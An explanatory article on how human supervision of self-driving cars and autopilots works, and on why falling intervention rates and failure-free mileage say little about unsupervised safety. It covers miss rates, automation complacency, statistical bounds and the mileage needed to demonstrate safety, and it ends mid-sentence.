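# Human supervision of autonomous systems: what near-zero intervention rates do and do not show

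## What supervision and intervention rates are

In human supervision of an autonomous system, a machine carries out a task by itself while a person watches, ready to correct it or take over. Airline crews have worked this way with autopilots for decades. Companies that develop self-driving cars put safety drivers in their test vehicles, and car owners do a similar job when they use a system that steers and brakes for them. An intervention is any act by which the supervisor corrects the machine or takes over from it. The intervention rate is the number of interventions per mile, per hour or per flight.

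As an autonomous system improves, interventions become rarer, and people eventually ask whether it still needs a human supervisor. The intervention rate alone can't settle this because it depends on the supervisor as well as the system. A supervisor who has stopped paying attention also intervenes less.

### The people who watch

A safety driver sits at the controls of a car that its makers hope will eventually run without one. The driver watches both the road and the car's behaviour, and brakes or steers as soon as the car responds wrongly to the road. Often there is no alarm, because the software that would raise it has failed to detect the problem. The driver has to react between the first visible sign of trouble and the impact. If the car swerves towards a cyclist, that may be only a second or two, since a car covers 44 feet every second at 30 miles an hour and 95 feet at 65. Where the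 supervisor sits varies by state. According to the website Understanding Robots, California regulators have so far required a safety driver behind the wheel of every Tesla robotaxi, while in Texas, early in 2026, most of the company's robotaxis carried a monitor in the passenger seat, away from the ordinary driving controls.

The owner of a car with driver assistance has nearly the same task but usually none of the training. In October 2025 a Changan car in assist mode hit a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane on an expressway in Jiangxi, China, killing a family of three. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds and that the system had failed to detect the trailer. The official investigation named the driver's distraction and over-reliance on the system as the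 primary causes.

An airline pilot on autopilot watches the instruments more than the view outside, checking altitude, speed, heading, engine readings and the autopilot's mode. The pilot can change the settings or switch the autopilot off and fly by hand, and a second pilot shares the checking. The crew often has minutes to work out what has gone wrong at cruising height, but may have only seconds close to the ground. Because the aircraft can't stop in midair, a pilot or the autopilot has to keep flying it while the crew thinks.

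"Remote operator" covers two jobs. A remote driver steers and brakes over a wireless link in real time, and so has as long to react as a person on board, minus the link's delay. A remote assistant does not drive. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. Since the vehicle has already stopped, the assistant can usually take some time. But an assistant who waits for calls learns only of problems the vehicle has recognised. If the software mistakes a solid object for a bag and drives on, the assistant gets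 no call. Companies have also lacked a shared standard for the job. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Releases Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors*, an industry announcement from August 2026, presents a common baseline for training and assessing remote assistants.

### Who the fallback is

The human fallback is the person expected to take over when the machine fails. SAE International, the engineering body that defined remote assistance, sorts driving automation into six levels, which differ largely in who that person is, if there is one.

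At Levels 1 and 2 the driver is always the fallback. A Level 1 system controls steering or speed and a Level 2 system controls both, but the driver has to watch the road, notice the system's mistakes and respond immediately. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving under defined conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The person may stop watching but must stay ready to drive when the system issues a request, and under the 2021 edition the system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after that request. A Level 4 system is its own fallback and brings the vehicle to a stable stop without help when something breaks or when the vehicle is about to leave the conditions it can handle. Level 5 is the same but is not restricted to defined conditions.

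SAE International distinguishes monitoring from being receptive. A person can hear a telephone ring, for example, without having been monitoring it. A Level 3 user only has to be receptive in this way, and so is a fallback for failures that the system detects or that anyone would feel, such as a burst tyre. A Level 2 driver is supposed to catch errors that the system has not detected, but a Level 3 user who is reading a newspaper offers little protection against them.

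The levels describe a design and the roles it assigns, not how reliable it is. SAE International's 2026 edition of the *Taxonomy and Definitions*, published in September, adds plain descriptions of each level (at Level 4, "human driving not needed to mitigate risk"), but also notes that the document is not a safety standard. Under its definitions, a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver. The manufacturer assigns the level, so a prototype can count as Level 4 by design while a safety driver sits in it because nobody yet knows whether the design works.

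Privately owned cars are, if anything, coming to rely more on a human fallback. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's 7 Series facelift and forecasts that Mercedes-Benz will drop its own from the S-Class, while hands-free Level 2 systems spread. The reasons include high cost, weak demand, slow regulation and liability, which falls on the manufacturer at Level 3 but stays with the driver at Level 2.

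### Three rates that people confuse

A hazardous error is an action or omission by the machine that will cause harm unless corrected, such as failing to brake for a stalled truck. Taking a corner clumsily is an error but not a hazardous one. The miss rate is the share of hazardous errors that the supervisor fails to correct in time. Exposure is the number of miles, hours or flights over which failures are counted.

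Suppose a test fleet drives one million miles, its safety drivers intervene 100 times, and one crash still happens. The intervention rate is one per 10,000 miles. The supervised failure rate, meaning harmful failures per mile with a supervisor present, is one per million miles. The unsupervised failure rate, meaning harmful failures per mile without a supervisor, cannot be calculated from these totals because it depends on how many interventions prevented a crash. If 4 did and the other 96 were precautionary, the fleet would have had 5 crashes without safety drivers. If 60 did, it would have had 61.

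But the drivers are not equally good. They missed one hazardous error in five in the first case and one in 61 in the second. The number of crashes is roughly the number of hazardous errors the machine made multiplied by the fraction the driver missed, so a record of a single crash does not by itself show how much each contributed.

If interventions fall to 10 in the next million miles, the machine may have improved. But the drivers may also have come to trust it and be catching fewer of its mistakes, or the company may have told them to stop taking over merely out of caution. The crash count should help distinguish these explanations, but a count of one or two can double or fall to zero by chance.

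A disengagement occurs when the driver or the system switches off a test vehicle's self-driving mode. California required companies to report these events. Disengagements overlap with interventions, but not every disengagement is an intervention, because a system can switch itself off before any person acts. The residual failure rate is the rate of harmful failures that remain after every safeguard in place, human or automatic, and it is the rate other road users are exposed to. For a car with a safety driver, it is the supervised rate. For an empty car, it still reflects any remaining automatic protection, such as a backup computer or the ability to stop at the roadside.

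### How rare the events are

For cars, the usual benchmark is the death rate in ordinary traffic. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* (2026), from the US federal road safety agency NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. That is one death in about 91 million miles. The full-year figure is a better benchmark than NHTSA's newer projection of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, because first quarters tend to run low. In 2015, for example, the rate was 1.03 in the first quarter and 1.15 for the whole year.

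The overall human rate is still a rough basis for comparison because it averages over drunk and sober drivers, motorcycles and lorries, and country roads at night and city streets at noon. A robotaxi confined to one city in mild weather faces a different mix, so a fair comparison would need the human rate for that mix.

A rider can learn almost nothing about a rate this low from personal experience. A hundred flawless rides of five miles each add up to 500 miles. At the national rate, an average human driver has roughly a 1 in 180,000 chance of being involved in a death over that distance. A car a thousand times deadlier would still complete all hundred rides without a death more than 99 times in 100. The hundred rides would have even odds of including a death only if the car killed somebody about every 720 miles.

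Less severe crashes happen more often than fatal ones, so they reveal more, but a few rides are still too few to show how often they occur. A writer for Understanding Robots took five robotaxi rides in San Francisco in 2026, three with Waymo and one each with Zoox and Tesla, and found all of them "basically flawless". The same article says human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, but cites no source. If the figure is 50,000 miles, a car ten times worse than a human would have a serious crash every 5,000 miles on average, and would finish a hundred five-mile rides without one about nine times in ten. The writer correctly concludes that nobody should expect to see a mistake in 10 or 100 typical rides, and adds that the Tesla ride was even weaker evidence because a human stood ready to step in. Even to begin estimating the rate of deaths takes mileage on the scale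 of the 270 million driverless miles that Waymo claims through July 2026.

### Bainbridge's argument

Rarity makes failures hard to count and also changes the person waiting for them. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial process plants with some examples from the flight deck. She started from the point that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal conditions that nobody could specify in advance.

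Those cases demand the most skill, and automation removes the practice that maintains it. Bainbridge argued that a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching a plant run itself may now be an inexperienced one. Yet he needs more skill than usual, because he takes over when something is already wrong. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to build up that feel. An operator who must act within seconds has no time to do this, so he acts on very little information.

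Watching an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cited laboratory work from 1950 for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's paper, also restates her point that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking for. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, those that rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

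Bainbridge based this argument on other people's studies and did not measure miss rates herself. Parts of it apply only loosely to driving, because a stalled truck is easier to recognize quickly than a chemical process that has begun to drift, and most safety drivers keep up their skills by driving outside work. Her point about checking applies better. She expected operators to stop monitoring a system effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. Researchers now call this automation complacency, meaning that people check an automated system less after finding it reliable. If she was right, the miss rate rises as the machine improves, and drivers are least prepared to intervene when the fleet is performing best.

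### What each kind of evidence can measure

Experiments can test whether she was right. Researchers can have people supervise a simulated machine, plant errors in it, and calculate a miss rate, because they know how many errors they planted. These experiments are less realistic, since a session of an hour or two has to contain far more errors than a good machine would produce in service.

Intervention records come from real roads and cover far more exposure, but they measure how often people stepped in. To estimate hazardous errors from these records, someone has to work out what would have happened without each intervention, and an error that nobody noticed and that did no harm may not be recorded. Accident investigations can establish in detail how one error got past one supervisor, but they give no rate, because investigators never see the errors that other supervisors caught. The long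 record of airline flying does yield very low failure rates, but these are for supervised flight, with two pilots on board.

Statistical theory converts exposure, such as miles driven, and the number of failures, even if it is zero, into an upper confidence bound. This is the highest failure rate still compatible with the observations at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. The bound holds only for conditions like those in which the miles were driven, and removing the driver changes those conditions.

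A company can measure the unsupervised failure rate directly only by running vehicles with nobody on board to take over, and the measurement applies only to that fleet on those roads, with remote assistants still available. Understanding Robots calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem" because regulators would like to know that a system is safe before they allow it on the streets in large numbers, but they can't find out until it is there in large numbers. A company removing the driver for the first time therefore has to rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Most of that evidence will come from supervised miles.

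## How rare machine errors and missed errors combine

A crash in a supervised car usually requires both a hazardous error by the machine and a miss by the supervisor. If the machine makes h hazardous errors per mile and the supervisor misses a fraction m of them, the supervisor correctly intervenes h(1 − m) times per mile. Failures then occur hm times per mile with supervision and h times per mile without it.

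Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has written about this interaction for years. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that a company testing on public roads has to account for both the failures it expects and how well its supervisors cope with them in practice. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023), a paper on monitoring safety drivers, also uses both, multiplying them to get the rate of failures that other people see.

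### A worked example

In a hypothetical fleet, the cars make one hazardous error per 100,000 miles, and safety drivers miss 5% of these errors. If every uncorrected error causes one crash, the fleet crashes once per 2 million miles with safety drivers and would crash once per 100,000 miles without them.

Suppose engineers cut the machine's error rate to a tenth of what it was. With much less to do, the drivers come to miss half of the errors instead of one in 20, so the supervised crash rate is still one per 2 million miles. The last column of the table shows a machine with a hundredth of the original error rate and drivers who no longer catch any errors.

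| Invented fleet, 50 million miles | Original machine | Ten times better | A hundred times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (m) | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Hazardous errors | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| Errors the drivers correct | 475 | 25 | 0 |
| Crashes with drivers | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Crashes without drivers | 500 | 50 | 5 |

When the machine gets ten times better, correct interventions fall from 475 to 25, a 19-fold drop, while crashes stay the same. A manager who looked only at interventions would therefore think the machine had improved almost twice as much as it had, and one who looked only at crashes would see no improvement. Neither number gives the 50 crashes the fleet would have without the drivers.

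More generally, if the error rate h falls by a factor a while the miss rate m rises by a factor b, the supervised rate is multiplied by b/a, so it falls only if b is smaller than a. If m had risen to 80% in the middle column, the better machine would have had 40 supervised crashes instead of 25.

But drivers' growing inattention can't offset the machine's progress forever, because m, the share of machine errors that drivers miss, cannot exceed 1. If drivers miss 5% of errors at the start, that share can rise at most 20-fold. Once the machine errs less than one-twentieth as often as it did at the start, supervised crashes are rarer than they were then, even if drivers miss every error. The difficult period comes before that, when the machine still errs often enough to matter but too rarely to keep drivers alert. Koopman and Osyk argued that this makes safety harder for a supervisor to assure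 as the machine matures, though they illustrated the effect with hypothetical curves, not measurements.

Only experiments can establish how far m rises, but the example shows why it might. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a driver of the original machine makes a correct intervention about once every 3,500 hours. With the better machine and less attentive drivers, a driver makes one about every 67,000 hours, or some 33 years of full-time work. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which is about AI in business generally, argues that better AI also weakens the economic incentive for oversight, so that organisations either overpay for supervision or gradually lose it.

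### "Nearly never" for one driver and for a fleet

At 12,000 miles a year, the owner of one of the original cars encounters a hazardous error about once in eight years. In any one year, nearly nine owners in ten encounter none. They understandably conclude that the car almost never makes a serious mistake, which matches what most of them have seen.

At the same error rate per mile, a fleet that drives 50 million miles a year, roughly as far as 4,200 such owners combined, has 500 hazardous errors a year, or more than one a day.

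One long journey without interventions is as weak evidence of safety as a hundred flawless robotaxi rides. The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors* (2026) mentions a Tesla that had just driven from Los Angeles to New York, roughly 2,800 miles, with zero interventions. A car that made a hazardous error every 10,000 miles, ten times as often as the original machine in the example, would still have about a three in four chance of completing that trip without one. As Koopman writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, "Getting lucky doesn't scale." The Drive also calls the Tesla's driving "far from flawless", so the car made mistakes even though no one intervened.

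A fleet's errors may also happen together. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, point out that every vehicle in a fleet has the same software defects, and that the same blizzard, clock change or Halloween costume can trigger them in many cars at once. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, quotes Koopman on what happens if all of a city's traffic lights go out. If 98% of the cars handle it correctly, a fleet of 1,000 still has 20 in trouble at the same moment. An average of one or two errors a day doesn't show these clusters, which matter when planning how many remote assistants to have on duty.

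### Precaution, wrong interventions and automatic safeguards

Real intervention logs also include precautionary interventions. If these occur at rate p, the total logged rate is h(1 − m) + p. Suppose the drivers in the example also take over ten times per 100,000 miles out of caution. The log then contains 10.95 interventions per 100,000 miles for the original machine and 10.05 for the machine that is ten times better, so the improvement almost disappears from the data. If the company tells its drivers to be less cautious and p halves, the logged rate falls by nearly half even though the machine has not changed.

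An outsider can seldom separate p from the rest. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that drivers started 86% of California disengagements in 2022 and 2023, some as a precaution, and that only 4% of the reports gave a distinct description of what had happened. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) adds that drivers take over because a ride is uncomfortable or because they are not confident that the car can handle a new traffic pattern.

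Interventions can also do harm. A driver who brakes hard for a plastic bag may cause the lorry behind to hit the car, and one who grabs the wheel may steer into the next lane. If wrong interventions cause c crashes per mile, the supervised failure rate is hm + c. The driver then makes the car safer only if c is less than h(1 − m), the rate of crashes he prevents. With the original machine, the drivers would have to cause 475 crashes in 50 million miles to cancel out the crashes they prevent. With the machine that is ten times better, 25 would be enough. This is a serious argument for eventually removing the driver, since a good enough machine will leave him preventing fewer crashes than he causes. To know when that point has arrived, the company needs separate estimates of h, m and c.

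Automatic safeguards add another factor. Templates for safety arguments by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a safety monitor with separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. If h is the rate of errors by the main driving software and s is the share that such safeguards fail to stop, an empty car crashes at a rate of hs and a supervised one at hsm + c. Safeguards that stop nine errors in ten would cut the original machine's unsupervised crash rate from one per 100,000 miles to one per million.

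However, both s and m vary with the kinds of errors that occur. As Zhao and colleagues note, the chance that a safeguard succeeds depends on which failures reach it, and that mix changes whenever engineers change the software. A monitor that reliably stops the car for a blocked lane helps little once the only remaining errors are misread traffic lights. Likewise, m depends on which errors the safeguards let through, because in this formula the driver sees only those.

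### Why the two failures are not independent

The product hm is exact if m is the miss rate for the errors this machine actually makes. Usually nobody knows that rate, so analysts take m from an experiment or an earlier version of the software. Multiplying that m by h works only if the driver's chance of missing an error is unrelated to the machine's chance of making one.

Another invented fleet drives 10 million miles, one million of them into low sun. The machine makes one hazardous error per million miles in clear conditions and one per 10,000 miles in glare, so it makes 9 errors in clear conditions and 100 in glare. The drivers would miss 2% of errors in clear conditions and 30% in glare, which averages 4.8% over all the miles. Applying that average to the 109 errors gives about 5 crashes, but the fleet would have about 30, because nearly all the errors occur in glare, when the drivers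 are also more likely to miss them.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how two quantities rise and fall together. Glare makes the covariance positive. Engineers ran into the same problem when they built backup computers. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, found that if the components' chance of failing varies with the operating environment, a redundant system is less reliable than it would be if they failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, reviewed the work on separate versions of a program that back each other up. They concluded that independence cannot safely be assumed and that the actual dependence is hard to measure.

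A human supervisor can also fail because the machine did. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied people who read X-ray films for cancer with the help of a computer, and modelled the correlation between the reader's failures and the computer's instead of assuming there was none. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, describe an operator who does not react to a danger because the computer raised no alarm. Similarly, if a driver relies on a warning chime and the software fails to detect a cyclist, the car neither brakes nor chimes, so the same fault defeats both the software and the driver. Remote assistance has the same weakness, and Koopman writes that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in the unfamiliar situations where they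 need help.

Dependence between machine errors and missed errors can also make supervision more effective. Koopman's team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, who are about the easiest people for a driver to see. If the remaining machine errors were all like that, drivers might catch more of them than an average miss rate would suggest. But the driver has to notice that the car has not detected the pedestrian, which is harder than noticing the pedestrian. For the first second or two, the driver may not be able to tell whether the car is about to brake.

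Most of the risk can come from one safeguard failing alone, even when its failure is more likely after another has failed. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) modelled a self-driving car whose driving decisions were more likely to fail when its perception had failed. Perception failures were so rare that most of the risk still came from wrong decisions about hazards the car had detected correctly and in time. That result depends on the numbers the modellers chose, but it suggests accounting for dependence by estimating the second safeguard's failure rate separately for each way the first can fail.

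### The heavy tail

Even a good estimate of h does not show what kinds of errors occur. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagined two vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. One has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The other has 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. After a billion miles of testing, about 1,000 surprises would have been recorded for each vehicle.

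The company with 100 types of surprise has seen each about ten times and, with luck, has fixed them all. The company with 100,000 types has seen only 1% of them, so if it fixes every one it has seen, its car will go 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million. The two records differ mainly in how often surprises repeat. When most are repeats, there are probably few types left to find, but when nearly all are new, the fixes made over a billion miles have barely reduced the rate of surprises.

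Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when its many rare outcomes together account for much of the probability. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post on Koopman's blog, warned that if real-world surprises are heavy-tailed, a company may never reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing failures as they occur. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, also identify the seemingly endless supply of low-probability situations as a critical bottleneck. Nobody has measured how heavy the tail is, and Koopman put a question mark after the heavy-tail label in his 2018 slides.

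Interventions can fall much faster than harm because drivers are more likely to miss the machine's rare errors than its common ones. Suppose a machine has a few common faults that cause 1,000 hazardous errors in 10 million miles. These errors are conspicuous and familiar, so drivers miss only 1% of them. The machine also has thousands of rare faults that together cause 100 errors over the same distance. These surprise the drivers, who miss 20% of them. The drivers intervene correctly 1,070 times, and the errors they miss cause 30 crashes, 10 from the common faults and 20 from the rare ones.

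Now suppose the engineers fix every common fault. Correct interventions fall by 93%, to 80, while crashes fall by only a third, to 20. Drivers are as attentive as before, but the remaining errors are harder to catch, so the average miss rate rises from under 3% to 20%. An analyst who applied the old miss rate to the improved machine would expect about 3 crashes instead of 20.

Repairs are also less certain to work than in these examples. Koopman, Kane and Black note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that a system debugged until it passes its tests is free only of the faults those tests can find. Koopman adds that retraining on a problem sometimes doesn't fix it, and cites a *WIRED* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

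One response is to search for failures rather than wait for them to occur. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that adding more data and computing power is too slow a way to reach a very low error rate in rare, critical scenarios. They propose making the search a separate step from fixing the failures, using a tool built by their company, Mobileye. Such a search could find a rare fault long before ordinary driving would, but only if the people and software doing the search can recognise it as a failure. Koopman doubts that anyone will catch enough of these rare failures in the foreseeable future.

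### Faults that a human driver hides

A human at the controls may keep the machine out of situations where it would make errors. Koopman, Kane and Black call this the human filter pitfall. People's actions, including avoiding some situations, shape a system's operating history, so the record may have gaps exactly where the system is weak. The paper's hypothetical example is an automatic emergency brake that works badly when an obstacle appears in a tight curve. Human drivers habitually slow down for such curves, so years of data may contain no sign of the problem. If a self-driving car then takes the curve as fast as its tyres allow, the fault will appear.

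The argument also applies to test fleets. Imagine a safety driver who always takes over before roadworks because the car handled them badly last year. The log shows one precautionary intervention with miles of perfect driving on either side. Any error the car would have made in the roadworks is counted in neither h(1 − m) nor hm, so an estimate of h from this log is too low, even if the analyst knows the miss rate exactly.

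Without a driver, the car has to get through the roadworks itself, and it may also have to deal with things nobody had thought of as part of driving, such as a passenger who leaves a door open. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that current safety standards include assumptions from human-supervised operation, and that running without a driver greatly widens the range of safety problems. The unsupervised failure rate may therefore be higher than the h a company measures with drivers on board.

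### Whether minor errors predict serious ones

Serious crashes are too rare to count quickly, but minor crashes could reasonably be used to estimate their rate, because the two occur in rough proportion among human drivers. The robotics site Robohub gives approximate figures: a minor "ding" every 100,000 miles, a police-reported crash every 500,000, an injury every 1.5 million and a death every 80 million. That is about 800 dings for each death. If self-driving cars kept to the same ratio, a fleet with one ding per 400,000 miles would have one death per 320 million miles, and its owner could estimate this fairly well after a few million miles. Zhao and colleagues reject the disengagement rate as a measure of safety, but they agree that many disengagements are near misses and that studying near misses is a powerful way to find out how far a system is from its target.

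The case for using minor incidents to predict serious ones is strongest where chance determines whether the same mistake ends mildly or badly. A car that follows too closely will often brake sharply, occasionally bump someone and rarely injure someone. If engineers lengthen the following distance, all three should become less frequent. The case is much weaker for a failure with no mild form. A car that can't detect a trailer lying across the road may give no earlier sign of the problem, and an excellent record of smooth braking is not evidence that it will detect the trailer.

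Minor errors can serve as a measure of serious ones only if the two share causes, each software update reduces them in about the same proportion, and the supervisor doesn't filter them differently. Koopman, Kane and Black note that anyone who extrapolates from minor crashes to deaths using ratios from human driving also has to show that self-driving cars crash in the same pattern as people do. In the example of common and rare faults, there were 36 correct interventions for every crash before the repair and 4 afterwards, so an estimate that relied on the first ratio would have been wrong by a factor of nine after the repair.

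A company could test the idea on its own records by sorting interventions by cause, removing the precautionary ones, estimating from several software versions how many minor errors accompany each crash, and checking whether that ratio predicts the next version's crashes. Zhao and colleagues think that better monitoring and log analysis might make such data usable. They would accept a forecast from past trends as one input to a safety argument if earlier forecasts had proved reliable. They would not rely on the trend alone, because any single update can make the machine worse, and the forecast won't reflect that until the next failure.

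## How much failure-free operation can prove

A fleet that has never had a fatal crash may be safe, or it may have been lucky. Luck becomes a less plausible explanation as the fleet drives more miles without a fatal crash, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### The rule of three

If a car has the same small probability r of a fatal failure in every mile, independent of every other mile, it completes n miles without one with probability (1 − r)^n, which is very nearly e^(−rn). After n failure-free miles, the 95% upper confidence bound on r is the value that makes this probability 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so rn is about 3 and the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A car with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing n miles without a failure.

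In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. They took the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark and calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The 2025 rate of 1.10 gives nearly the same answer, 272 million miles.

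If someone dies during the test, the fleet has to drive further. One death raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the required distance rises from 275 million miles to 435 million. With two deaths, it rises to 578 million.

As Zhao and colleagues explain, "95% confidence" describes how hard it is for a car less safe than a human driver to pass the test. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being as safe as a human driver, because that chance also depends on how likely the car was to be that safe before the test.

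If safety drivers were on board, a record of 275 million miles without a death puts an upper bound only on the supervised failure rate. If the drivers miss 5% of the errors that would otherwise kill someone, the unsupervised rate could be 20 times as high as that bound, or one death every 4.6 million miles. It could be even higher if they miss a smaller share. At a 5% miss rate, the fleet would need 5.5 billion miles without a death to bring the bound on the unsupervised rate down to the human level from deaths alone, and the company would also have to know the miss rate.

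### Why a 20% improvement takes billions of miles

Kalra and Paddock also estimated that a fleet whose true death rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show that it was safer. That is 18 times as many miles as before.

The 275 million miles are the best case, in which nobody dies. A car as safe as a human driver would be involved in three deaths over that distance on average, and would have only a 5% chance of being involved in none. If the car were 20% safer, that chance would be about 9%. For the chance to reach 80%, the car would need to be about 13 times as safe as a human driver. A car that is only slightly safer than a human driver will almost certainly be involved in some deaths, so its makers have to show that there were fewer than human drivers would have caused.

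Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would be involved in about 54 deaths and the safer car in about 43, a gap of 11. But a count of rare, independent events typically varies by about its square root, which for 43 is 6.6. For 95% confidence the gap has to be about 1.6 times that, or just under 11, so 5 billion miles is just enough. After 1 billion miles the expected counts are about 11 and 9, and a difference of two deaths could easily be chance. The gap grows in proportion to the miles while the random variation grows only with their square root, so a long enough test will distinguish any two different rates, but halving the difference between them roughly quadruples the miles needed.

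Even 5 billion miles of driving gives only about a 50% chance of demonstrating that the safer car is better than human drivers, because about half the time it will have more deaths than expected. Kalra and Paddock estimate that an 80% chance would require 11 billion miles. If the car were only 5% safer than human drivers, it would require 215 billion.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
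|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without an event to match it | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars is a small fleet, and a larger one would collect the miles much faster. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 thread on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, showed this with another RAND result, that estimating a human-level death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. A hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far, but 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would need 14. A company that has sold millions of cars could go faster still, but privately owned cars with driver assistance have drivers, so their miles measure the death rate under human supervision.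 The company would also change the software many times in 14 years. The human benchmark changes too. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced the same problem long before self-driving cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, a test to demonstrate that rate would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

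Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which gives the probability of future success directly. For an observer with no initial opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 such hours, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of running for another million. It would need to have already run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of running for a billion more.

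Fixing faults as they appear does not remove this limit. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of one command and control system and repeatedly estimated its mean time to the next failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of operation.

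A development method's past success is also limited evidence that its next product will succeed. If a method has produced n successful products and no failures, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in the same period, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that statistical methods could not establish the reliability of ordinary software or of systems that run several separately written versions of a program. Experiments cannot confirm that the versions fail independently when failures are so rare.

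Whether testing can support a reliability claim depends on the claim, the confidence required and the budget for testing. Some engineers have read these results as setting a fixed lower limit on the failure rate that testing can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never proposed such a limit. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Ashmore also warned that where quantification is possible, merely following a standard may mean missing chances to reduce the risk.

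Safety is easier to demonstrate for cars than for aircraft software. At 30 miles an hour, the death rate for human driving is about one per 3 million hours, which is roughly 300 times less demanding than the aviation requirement. A large fleet can drive 275 million miles, which by the rule of three is enough to show that it matches human drivers if there are no deaths. But some developers aim to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and demonstrating that would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

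### Starting from what the assessor already believes

Assessors use more than mileage to judge a car. They may know that a simple, thoroughly checked safety system backs up the main driving software, and it seems wasteful to ignore this. A Bayesian calculation can include such knowledge in the "prior", the probabilities the assessor assigns to every possible failure rate before the test and then revises using the results. But when a fleet has had no deaths, or only one or two, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one.

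Zhao and colleagues' conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less. In their main example, the assessor has to state two beliefs:

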